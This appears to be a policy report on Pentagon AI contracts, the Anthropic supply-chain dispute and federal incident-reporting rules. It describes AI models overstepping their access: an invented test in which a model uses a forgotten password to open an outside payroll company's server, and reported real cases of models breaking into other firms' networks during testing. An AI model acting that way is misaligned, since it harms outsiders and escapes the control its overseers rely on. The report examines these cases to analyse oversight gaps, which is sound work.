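Developers improve their models partly by learning where the models fail, and the military can show them failures that no commercial customer can. For example, a developer that learned its model repeatedly missed a particular kind of flaw in the software that controls a ship's engines could train the next version on similar code, and the improvement might carry over to its commercial products. A company that values such feedback would probably build special versions for the military, hire people with security clearances and direct some of its research towards military tasks.

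The contracts allow briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", according to text published by The Intercept. Information from the Pentagon may therefore affect what a company builds and which products everyone else can get. The clause permits that influence but does not show that it has changed a release. There is firmer evidence of special versions for government. Anthropic's complaint says the company developed Claude models that help the department protect national security, and OpenAI's contract covers "Mission Models" for similar purposes.

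### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most specific evidence of a customer trying to shape a model concerns refusals. Developers train their models to decline some requests, such as a stranger's request for working malicious code. The Intercept obtained two documents that suggest the Pentagon wanted this to happen as rarely as possible:

- P00003, the expanded version of OpenAI's agreement, seeks technology with "minimal refusal rates".
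- The form that both sides signed on February 6, 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003.

Together, the documents imply that OpenAI accepted the clause, but OpenAI and the Pentagon deny it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the released text "appears to be an earlier draft" that the department proposed, and that the department removed the wording before signing, after OpenAI rejected it.

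There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept asked only for final, executed documents and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the text was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

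The signed form and OpenAI's denial could both be accurate. P00003 is an amendment number, and an early draft could have the same number as the signed version, so the Pentagon might have released the draft by mistake. The lawyer's first answer is evidence against that explanation, but it is weak evidence because it was quickly retracted. The full executed amendment would show which text the two sides signed.

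OpenAI confirms that the Pentagon proposed the language, so the request is well documented and only OpenAI's acceptance of it is in dispute.

Low refusal rates are useful for legitimate cybersecurity work. A red team testing its own server needs a model that will reliably write attacks on it. But a refusal can also stop a prohibited use at the moment someone attempts it. If the model doesn't refuse, the developer has to detect the misuse through monitoring or rely on the agency to prevent it.

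A badly chosen measure could also discourage useful caution. In the invented payroll test, a model that stopped to ask before using the forgotten password would have avoided breaking into an outsider's server. If the customer counted that pause as a refusal, the developer would have a reason to train the model not to ask. The contract's definition of a refusal is therefore important, but it is not public.

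### Influence on government strategy

A company that advises a customer on strategy has an incentive to recommend more of what it sells. It might also hold back public criticism to keep its place in the discussions. The contracts give developers the opportunity to advise on strategy. Google's agreement, for example, has the company "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI".

Heidy Khlaaf objects to companies forecasting their own risks and says the forecasts tend to emphasise a supposed AI arms race. Suppliers stand to gain from stressing that risk, because the natural response is to buy more AI sooner. Khlaaf calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when AI companies take over judgements with life-or-death consequences. A developer may still sincerely believe in the arms race, and its advice might be right.

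Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic statement of the idea. The term fits the Pentagon's relationship with AI developers only loosely, because the Pentagon is their customer rather than their regulator. It fits better under the "regulation by contract" that Jessica Tillipman describes, because the developer helps write the rules it must follow.

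Showing capture would require evidence that the Pentagon adopted a company's advice to the public's detriment. The released contracts show only that the companies had a chance to advise it. Their influence also appears to have limits. Anthropic was deeply involved in the Pentagon's classified work, yet in early 2026 it could not get the Pentagon to accept its two restrictions.

### Reputation with other buyers

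Government work can both help and hurt a developer's reputation. A bank choosing an AI supplier may take a Pentagon contract as a sign that the product is secure, but consumers and potential recruits may dislike the same contract. The developer will therefore probably advertise the award and its safeguards, and say less about clauses that make it look too accommodating to the government.

The backlash against OpenAI's February deal shows that public pressure can change a contract. Altman approached the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, according to Axios, and the added surveillance protections followed within days. The money at stake had not changed, so public criticism is the most plausible explanation for the revision.

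Anthropic gained from its refusal, at least with some audiences. LightSource notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US ranking of free apps on February 28, the day after the dispute peaked. Semafor reported that most of the company's fights with the White House had strengthened its reputation among the engineers it wants to recruit.

Business customers might react differently. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead them to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every plausible risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers have done any of these things. Rao gave a more specific estimate in a court statement, saying the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple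 billions of dollars". Part of that loss would come from the threat of exclusion itself, because the government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

If Rao was right, the government's effect on private customers matters much more to a developer than the government's own payments. So far, Anthropic's growth shows little sign that it has lost private business. Its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July and rose to $81 billion by the end of October. It might have grown even faster without the dispute, and court rulings may have limited the damage. But another developer could reasonably conclude that its business would survive refusing the Pentagon, at least while demand is this strong.

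### Did contracts change the rules on military use?

OpenAI and Google relaxed their published rules before they signed the 2025 agreements. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to use its AI for certain kinds of surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. OpenAI received its Pentagon award about 17 months after its policy change, and Google received its award five months after dropping the pledge.

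The 2025 agreements therefore cannot have caused either change, though the hope of winning such agreements could have. That would be hard to show without internal records or testimony from the people who made the decisions.

In 2023, before OpenAI lifted its general ban on military use, the Pentagon already had the company's models through Microsoft, TechRadar reported. The ban therefore mainly prevented OpenAI from selling directly what Microsoft could already supply. When OpenAI changed the policy, it said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools to protect open-source software, and that the old wording had left unclear whether such work was allowed. By OpenAI's own account, defensive cyber work for the government was one reason for the change. A narrow exception would have covered that work, but OpenAI removed the whole ban and kept a prohibition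 on developing weapons.

The argument about Google rests mostly on timing. Google already sold cloud services to the Pentagon, and some of its competitors were seeking military work, so the change could reflect the influence of an existing customer, the hope of winning a new one, or a shift in attitudes across the industry.

There is better evidence of pressure after a contract begins. In early 2026 the Pentagon used negotiations over expanding its existing agreements to seek broader rights to use the models, and OpenAI's published terms allow "all lawful purposes", subject to listed restrictions. Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend points out that companies were still describing "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems". That phrase could cover harmless software agents as well as weapons, so it does not prove that any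 company broke its commitments. But Goodfriend is right that a published principle is weak evidence of a company's conduct unless the contract repeats it. A contract does not always loosen a developer's rules, however. Anthropic signed the same kind of prototype agreement, kept its restrictions and lost the follow-on deal.

### The case for working with the military

Government work can also improve a developer's behaviour. A military customer that fears foreign spies may demand stronger security than a commercial buyer would, and some of those improvements could protect the developer's other customers too. A developer also cannot negotiate limits on a military system that it does not help supply.

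OpenAI makes a version of the second argument. It said its classified deal had more safeguards than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The Intercept objected in March 2026 that OpenAI's claims were impossible to verify because it had released only snippets of the contract.

The refusal dispute may be the best example in OpenAI's favour. If Evans's account is correct, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse requests, OpenAI objected, and the Pentagon gave way. In that case a supplier would have restrained its customer, and the public learned of it only because of a lawsuit. The surveillance protections are a more mixed example, because OpenAI obtained them as a supplier but only after outsiders criticised the first version.

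A developer probably has more influence over a contract's terms before it signs than over how officials use its model afterwards. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", even though the defence secretary had already banned them. The military evidently found the models hard to give up, which should have given Anthropic some bargaining power but did not give it control over how the military used them.

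## What government can do to a supplier that refuses its terms

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else. In 2026 the US government went further with Anthropic. Officials labelled the company a security risk under two laws and told defence contractors to stop doing business with it. In June the administration also restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models. A court struck down one label in August, but a different court upheld the other in September, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's models out of its systems.

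### Powers beyond choosing another supplier

Federal agencies can suspend or debar a contractor, which shuts it out of new government work. They normally have to tell the company why and let it respond. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the defence secretary skip that procedure. Congress passed it in 2010, when legislators worried that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or maliciously tamper with a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or commanding forces.

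Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two cases, listed the required steps in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before designating a supplier, the secretary must:

1. consult procurement officials, who rely on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence;
2. find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available;
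3. notify congressional committees, and explain which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work.

The secretary can then exclude the company from supplying those systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The law does not let him bind other agencies, or stop a defence contractor from using the company's products in unrelated work.

A second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, creates a similar power in section 4713 of title 41. Its definition of the risk refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary", so the government can more easily use it against a domestic company with no hostile ties. A company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

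The Pentagon can also try to use the contract to settle how it may use a supplier's AI. On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the department buys AI services. Such a clause removes any restriction that a supplier adds on top of the law. It matters most where the law does not yet address what the technology can do, because the supplier's own policy may be the only restriction.

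Two other powers do not depend on a contract. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. Export controls let it restrict who receives sensitive technology, even within the United States, because the rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's home country.

### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

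US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, so hacking was not in dispute.

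Both limits were only written promises. According to evidence that the government did not dispute, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A monitoring tool on the government version of Claude recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them. If Claude had acted outside its permitted scope on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone there told the company.

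Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called these concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and indispensable.

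Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page risk memo from Michael dated March 2 and formal determinations that Hegseth signed on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

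Anthropic's competitors soon took its place on classified systems, starting with OpenAI. The plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil collapsed, as Vincent reported.

More than 100 corporate customers soon contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. A contractor in that position may find it easier to drop Anthropic altogether than to prove that none of Claude's output reached a military system.

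### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on both laws.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | Designation blocked, March 26 | Request to block it refused, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |

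In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She thought the memo, which had to justify a finding of possible sabotage, mainly described a company that had argued in public. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as direct evidence that the government was punishing speech, which the First Amendment protects even when the subject is a contract negotiation. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because the same restrictions had been in force for two years while the company received security clearances and praise.

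She also found that section 3252 did not fit the facts, because Congress had aimed it at covert acts and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After the company explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". But the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, and Lin saw no evidence that this testing would fail.

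The Pentagon had skipped two of the legal safeguards. Its records contained no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation took effect. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company.

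Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic, and it did. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. That is a good reason to change suppliers, and the Pentagon could act on it without calling Anthropic a saboteur.

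The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it let the designation stand while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

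Both courts were assessing largely the same reasons, most from Michael's memo. The different wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement, but the judges also differed over how far to trust the department. At the hearing in May, Katsas said a model would still be "unpredictable" even if the government tested it, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier model. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

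On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also argued that he had denied the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

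The upheld designation restricts contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, but not their other dealings with Anthropic. Some contractors may go further than it requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### The June directive on foreign nationals

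The administration restricted Anthropic again in June 2026, ordering it to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users, while Fable 5 was a limited version that Anthropic had just released widely. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release.

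The government gave a potential security issue as its reason for the order. Anthropic did not think the issue justified the order but complied by disabling both models for all its customers, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, in the Winnipeg Free Press. Americans lost access too, even though the order was about foreigners, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

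Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency had recently used Mythos to find weaknesses in classified systems. It hires US citizens, so a rule about foreign nationals should not have excluded its staff. The general shutdown most likely explains the loss, although the supply-chain dispute may have contributed.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them regularly used other models for the same work. If they were right, a foreign attacker could switch to another model, so the directive would do little to stop attacks while depriving defenders of a useful tool. Many of the signatories wanted the tool back for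 their own work, but a government tester could check their claim about the models' abilities by running several models on the same tasks.

The shutdown was temporary. CISA was scanning government code with Mythos by July, and Anthropic has since released a newer public model, Fable 5.2. It is less clear whether the government withdrew the directive or Anthropic found a way to comply while serving everyone else. It is also unclear which law officials used, though the directive worked much like an export control on technology shared with foreigners.

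The directive's stated concern was the models, not anything Anthropic had refused to do. No public evidence shows that officials intended it as further punishment for the contract dispute, though it could look that way because relations were already bad.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse a lawful use?

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but cannot remove a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, made a practical version of this argument after Lin's ruling, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor supplying something critical to a mission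 while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

The best evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a negotiating session on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. No commander would want to do that during an attack. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but its offer would have had a company executive approving a military decision.

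A supplier's refusal to sell is a veto only if the customer cannot buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government's stronger argument is that Claude might remain in contractors' products after the Pentagon stopped buying it directly. But ordinary procurement rules appear to deal with risky subcontractors, and Lin found nothing in the records to explain why those rules would have been inadequate.

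The government therefore has a good case for refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from several developers, but a much weaker case for punishing the company. Punishment also affects companies outside the dispute by deterring them, and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. At a hearing, she asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

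### Did either episode change what developers report?

There is no direct evidence that the government's actions against Anthropic led any company to withhold an incident report. The closest evidence is about speech in general. In a brief in the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology and its potential for catastrophic misuse. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Both groups supported Anthropic and were describing what they feared would happen, and neither gave an example of a company withholding a report.

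Developers' conduct since then gives some reason to doubt a large effect. Anthropic kept criticising and suing the government. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, as The Intercept noted. The companies had therefore not gone silent, but outsiders cannot tell what else they might have disclosed. The affected companies could also have discovered the break-ins themselves, which gave the developers a separate reason to disclose them first.

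The effect could plausibly arise because Michael held even private remarks against Anthropic. One of the company's executives had asked another software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The question reached the Pentagon, and Michael cited it as a reason for distrust, although Anthropic did not try to stop the use and later confirmed it had no objection. An engineer at another developer might now hesitate to ask a military customer why a model had behaved strangely. The D.C. Circuit judges' comments about unpredictability add to the problem, because a report that a model left its permitted scope is evidence that the model is unpredictable.

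A developer that hid an incident from the Pentagon would be taking a large risk, because officials who found out would have a far better reason for distrust than any Anthropic gave them. But much of Michael's complaint was about Anthropic's statements to the press, so a cautious developer might well report an incident to its government customer and tell no one else. The customer would be as well informed as before, but the public would not know that anything had changed.

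## Audits and security duties that come with a federal contract

A federal contract can require an AI developer to secure the government's data, report certain break-ins and open its records to auditors. Most of these duties are older than frontier AI. Officials designed them for contractors that hold government information and might lose it, so they are less suited to cases where a contractor's own model breaks into someone else's computers.

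| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who gets the information | What becomes public | Under an OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP (cloud services) | Incident likely to affect the confidentiality or integrity of agency data | 15 minutes to one business day | FedRAMP and affected agencies | Certification status, but not incident reports | Depends on the service, not the type of agreement |
| Defence incident reporting | Incident affecting a contractor system that holds covered defence information, or critical support | 72 hours from discovery | The Pentagon | Nothing by default | Only if written in |
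| CMMC (security certification) | Contract that calls for an assessment | Before award, then yearly affirmations | The Pentagon | Nothing by default | Only if written in |
| False Claims Act | Knowingly false claim for payment | Usually six years to sue | Justice Department and a court | The case, once a judge unseals it | Applies anyway |
| Inspector general | A complaint or the inspector's own decision | None | Agency head and Congress | Most unclassified reports | Applies anyway |
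| GAO | A request from Congress, a legal mandate or GAO's own decision | None | Congress | Most unclassified reports | Company records usually only with an audit clause |

### Security authorisation for cloud services

The General Services Administration runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has vetted commercial cloud services for federal use since 2011. An assessor examines a service once, and many agencies can then rely on the result. Certificates now come in four classes, A to D. Class C corresponds to the older "Moderate" level and Class D to "High".

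FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* also requires certified providers to report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. FedRAMP (2026) defines this data as material that an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply, and excludes telemetry and similar data that the provider generates. An official's prompts to a chatbot would therefore count, but the provider's record of how the model behaved might not.

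A Class C provider has one hour to report a serious incident, and a Class D provider has 15 minutes. The clock starts only when the provider concludes that it has to report. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) explains that this could be hours or even days after the provider first detects the problem. The rules call for a prompt evaluation, but according to the same notice, a provider that regularly waits days before starting one is not in violation.

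Providers send their reports to FedRAMP and the affected agencies. They used to report to CISA as well, but the new rules leave that to the agencies, since a provider can't tell whether the exposed files were state secrets or copies of public documents. This should spare CISA some false alarms, but CISA may hear nothing if an agency fails to pass the report on.

The new rules bind existing certificate holders from January 1, 2027, with a grace period. The older rule for legacy authorisations, in FedRAMP's *Incident Communication*, is broader. It requires providers to report a suspected or confirmed incident within one hour of identifying it, and it also covers a loss of availability, such as an outage. FedRAMP acknowledged that most providers were not properly following the old procedures, so the rule may have achieved less than its wording suggests.

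The public sees very little of this. Since July 2026, FedRAMP's online marketplace has shown a service's certification history and whether it is under a corrective action plan (FedRAMP, 2026). A reader could learn that a service is under such a plan without learning what happened. FedRAMP had also proposed that providers publish reports on their services' availability, but after industry comments it limited those reports to customers and other parties with a direct interest.

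### Reporting break-ins to the Pentagon

The main defence rule is a contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The Pentagon rearranged its cybersecurity clauses in 2026 but kept this one, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

The clause protects "covered defense information", unclassified but sensitive material such as technical drawings of military equipment. A contractor may receive it from the Pentagon or produce it while doing the work. An unclassified contractor system that stores, processes or transmits this information is a "covered contractor information system".

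A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting such a system, or the covered information on it, must report it through a Pentagon website within 72 hours. The same deadline applies if the incident affects the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical, such as military airlift. The contractor must also look for compromised data and accounts, keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and, if the Pentagon asks, give it access for a forensic investigation.

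None of this goes to the public. The Pentagon must protect information that identifies the contractor or reveals its commercial secrets. It may share what it learns with organisations whose missions the information could affect or that could help respond to the incident, but the clause does not require it to warn anyone.

Contractors get some protection for being candid. Under *Subpart 204.73*, the codified instructions for Pentagon contracting officers, a reported cyber incident is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. This protection matters after the Anthropic dispute, in which officials treated a supplier's openness as a reason for distrust. But it covers only the contractor's compliance with its security duties, so it would not stop an official from concluding that a model is unpredictable.

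Much of what frontier developers do for the Pentagon may fall outside the clause:

- The codified instructions exempt purchases made up solely of commercial off-the-shelf products. An ordinary chatbot subscription could qualify.
- The instructions cover contracts and subcontracts and do not mention OTAs, which are not procurement contracts. A prototype agreement has the 72-hour rule only if the two sides write it in.
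- The clause covers unclassified contractor systems. Classified work has its own security rules, so an incident on a classified network would follow a different and less visible route.

If a developer supplies its model through an intermediary, the intermediary must pass the clause on to the developer when the developer's part of the work involves covered information. The developer then reports break-ins directly to the Pentagon and gives the intermediary only the incident number. Few other arrangements would require a developer with no direct Pentagon contract to tell the Pentagon about a break-in.

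### A break-in at an outsider's server

Suppose the invented payroll test took place under an ordinary Pentagon contract that includes the defence clause. As before, the model uses the forgotten password to open private employers' salary files on an outside payroll company's server. The practice copy contains only made-up records, and the payroll company does no defence work. The developer's security team notices the next morning and has to decide whether the 72-hour reporting period has begun.

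1. The episode is a cyber incident. Under the clause, anything done over a network counts if it compromises a system or its data, or could harm them. The system can belong to anyone, and the definition does not require a human attacker or a malicious motive.
2. The payroll server is not a covered contractor system, because it holds no covered defence information and nobody operates it for a defence contractor.
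3. The developer's test environment is not a covered system either, since it contains only invented records.
4. The contract does not designate the test as operationally critical support.

The reporting period does not start, because the developer must report an incident only if it affects something the clause protects, and this one does not.

The answer would be the opposite if the practice copy had included a real, controlled diagram of a military network and the model had transferred it to the payroll server. The developer would then have had 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, even though the private employers' salary files would be just as exposed as before. It would also have to search for compromised defence information, but the clause would not require it to notify the payroll company.

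FedRAMP would not fill the gap. The salary files are not federal customer data, and the payroll company could not be one of FedRAMP's "affected parties", which are all federal entities. FedRAMP's rules do cover AI agents that harm a provider's government customers. Its notice gives an agent with "far too many permissions" as a possible cause of the most severe kind of incident, in which an insider account destroys a cloud service. But the provider would not have to report an agent to FedRAMP for doing the same damage to an unrelated party's service.

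This design is sensible because an agency needs to know quickly if someone has taken its data, and it would probably read the reports less carefully if they included every incident at a large technology company. FedRAMP says its reports are meant to let an affected agency start its own response, rather than to provide general threat intelligence.

A customer that buys an AI agent depends on how it behaves, including outside the customer's own systems. If a model had used a stranger's password a week before a Pentagon office was due to connect it to a live network, the office would want to know, even if no Pentagon files were involved. The two main federal customer rules would not require the developer to tell the office, though the developer might volunteer the information or a different law might require a report to someone else.

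### Security certification and false statements

The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors follow its security requirements. Level 1 covers basic safeguards. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and uses the requirements in NIST publication SP 800-171. Level 3 adds controls for the most sensitive work involving that information.

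The Pentagon had planned to start requiring outside assessors for many Level 2 contracts on November 10, 2026. In July it suspended that step and the later ones, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60 Day Review* (2026). The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from existing and new contracts. The suspension came by memo, and the underlying regulations remain in force, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*. The Pentagon could therefore presumably bring back outside assessments without writing new regulations.

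The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half supported the pause. Smaller companies had complained about the cost, but that argument is much weaker for a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department is relying on self-assessments and evaluations by government staff in the meantime. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a system that depends less on checks at a single point in time, partly because of advanced AI threats. With or without that change, the assessments would examine how a contractor protects information but wouldn't test what its model might do to other people's systems.

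When a contractor assesses its own security, the penalty for lying matters more. The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money or knowingly uses a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee or other insider can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

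In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP reached a $4.6 million settlement with the Justice Department in a cybersecurity case that a whistleblower had started. The company had reported a score of 104, out of a maximum of 110, for its compliance with SP 800-171. A consultant later told it that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure for almost a year, by which time the government had served it with a subpoena. The Pentagon does not publish these scores, so without the lawsuit outsiders would probably never have seen either number.

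The False Claims Act applies to claims for payment under any kind of agreement, including an OTA, but it does not create a general duty to report incidents. Bureauify's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting for Government Contractors*, a vendor's guide, warns that missing the 72-hour deadline can lead to liability under the Act. A late report is not in itself a false claim, but liability is possible if the contractor also sought payment while falsely stating or implying that it had complied. In the payroll example, the developer had no duty to report under the defence clause, so it would be hard to base a case on its silence. The Act is even less likely to apply to an unpaid test, because the developer asks for no money.

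A false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew about a test incident and kept paying, a court might well conclude that the false statement did not matter. The Act is therefore better suited to cases where a developer deceives the government than to cases where both conceal an incident.

### Inspectors general and GAO

Auditors can ask about matters that reporting rules don't cover. Each large agency has an inspector general, who investigates waste, fraud and misconduct in its programmes and can examine the agency's files and subpoena documents from companies. Inspectors general normally publish their unclassified reports online. In the payroll example, an inspector general could investigate why the practice copy contained a live password, which concerns the agency's conduct as much as the developer's.

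The defence secretary has a special power to block the Pentagon's inspector general from carrying out an audit or investigation that touches on intelligence, operational plans or certain other sensitive matters, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress. Offensive cyber work would be an obvious candidate for such an order.

GAO works for Congress and has a broad right to see agency records. According to OpenJurist's *31 USC 716*, though, it can subpoena a private company's records only where a law or the company's own agreement gives it access. Ordinary negotiated contracts above a modest value generally give it that access. Some foreign intelligence and counterintelligence records are exempt, which could prevent GAO from examining the NSA's use of a model.

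For prototype OTAs, the answer depends on the amount of money and on the company's recent history. As section 4022 of title 10 stood when the Pentagon made the 2025 awards, an agreement providing for payments of more than $5 million had to let GAO examine the records of the companies taking part. This access ends three years after the final payment, and there are several ways around it:

- The requirement does not apply to a company that made no other agreement giving government auditors access in the previous year.
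- If a company's only government agreements in that year were OTAs or cooperative agreements, GAO can see only the types of records that those agreements opened to auditors.
- A senior contracting official can waive the clause in the public interest, but must notify Congress and GAO first.

The first exception was useful to the startups that OTAs are meant to attract, and a frontier developer new to government work might have qualified for it in 2025. The large developers now have several federal agreements, which would make it harder for them to qualify.

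It is unclear whether OpenAI's award exceeds the threshold, because the announced ceiling of $200 million is far above it but the roughly $2 million in the award record is below it. If the signed agreement provides for payments up to the announced ceiling, GAO should have access unless an exception applies. If it provides for only the smaller sum and leaves the rest to later amendments, the original agreement may not have needed an audit clause.

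Auditors who have access to records may also never examine them. GAO usually starts an audit at the request of Congress, and a legislator is unlikely to request one for an incident that neither the developer nor the agency has mentioned.

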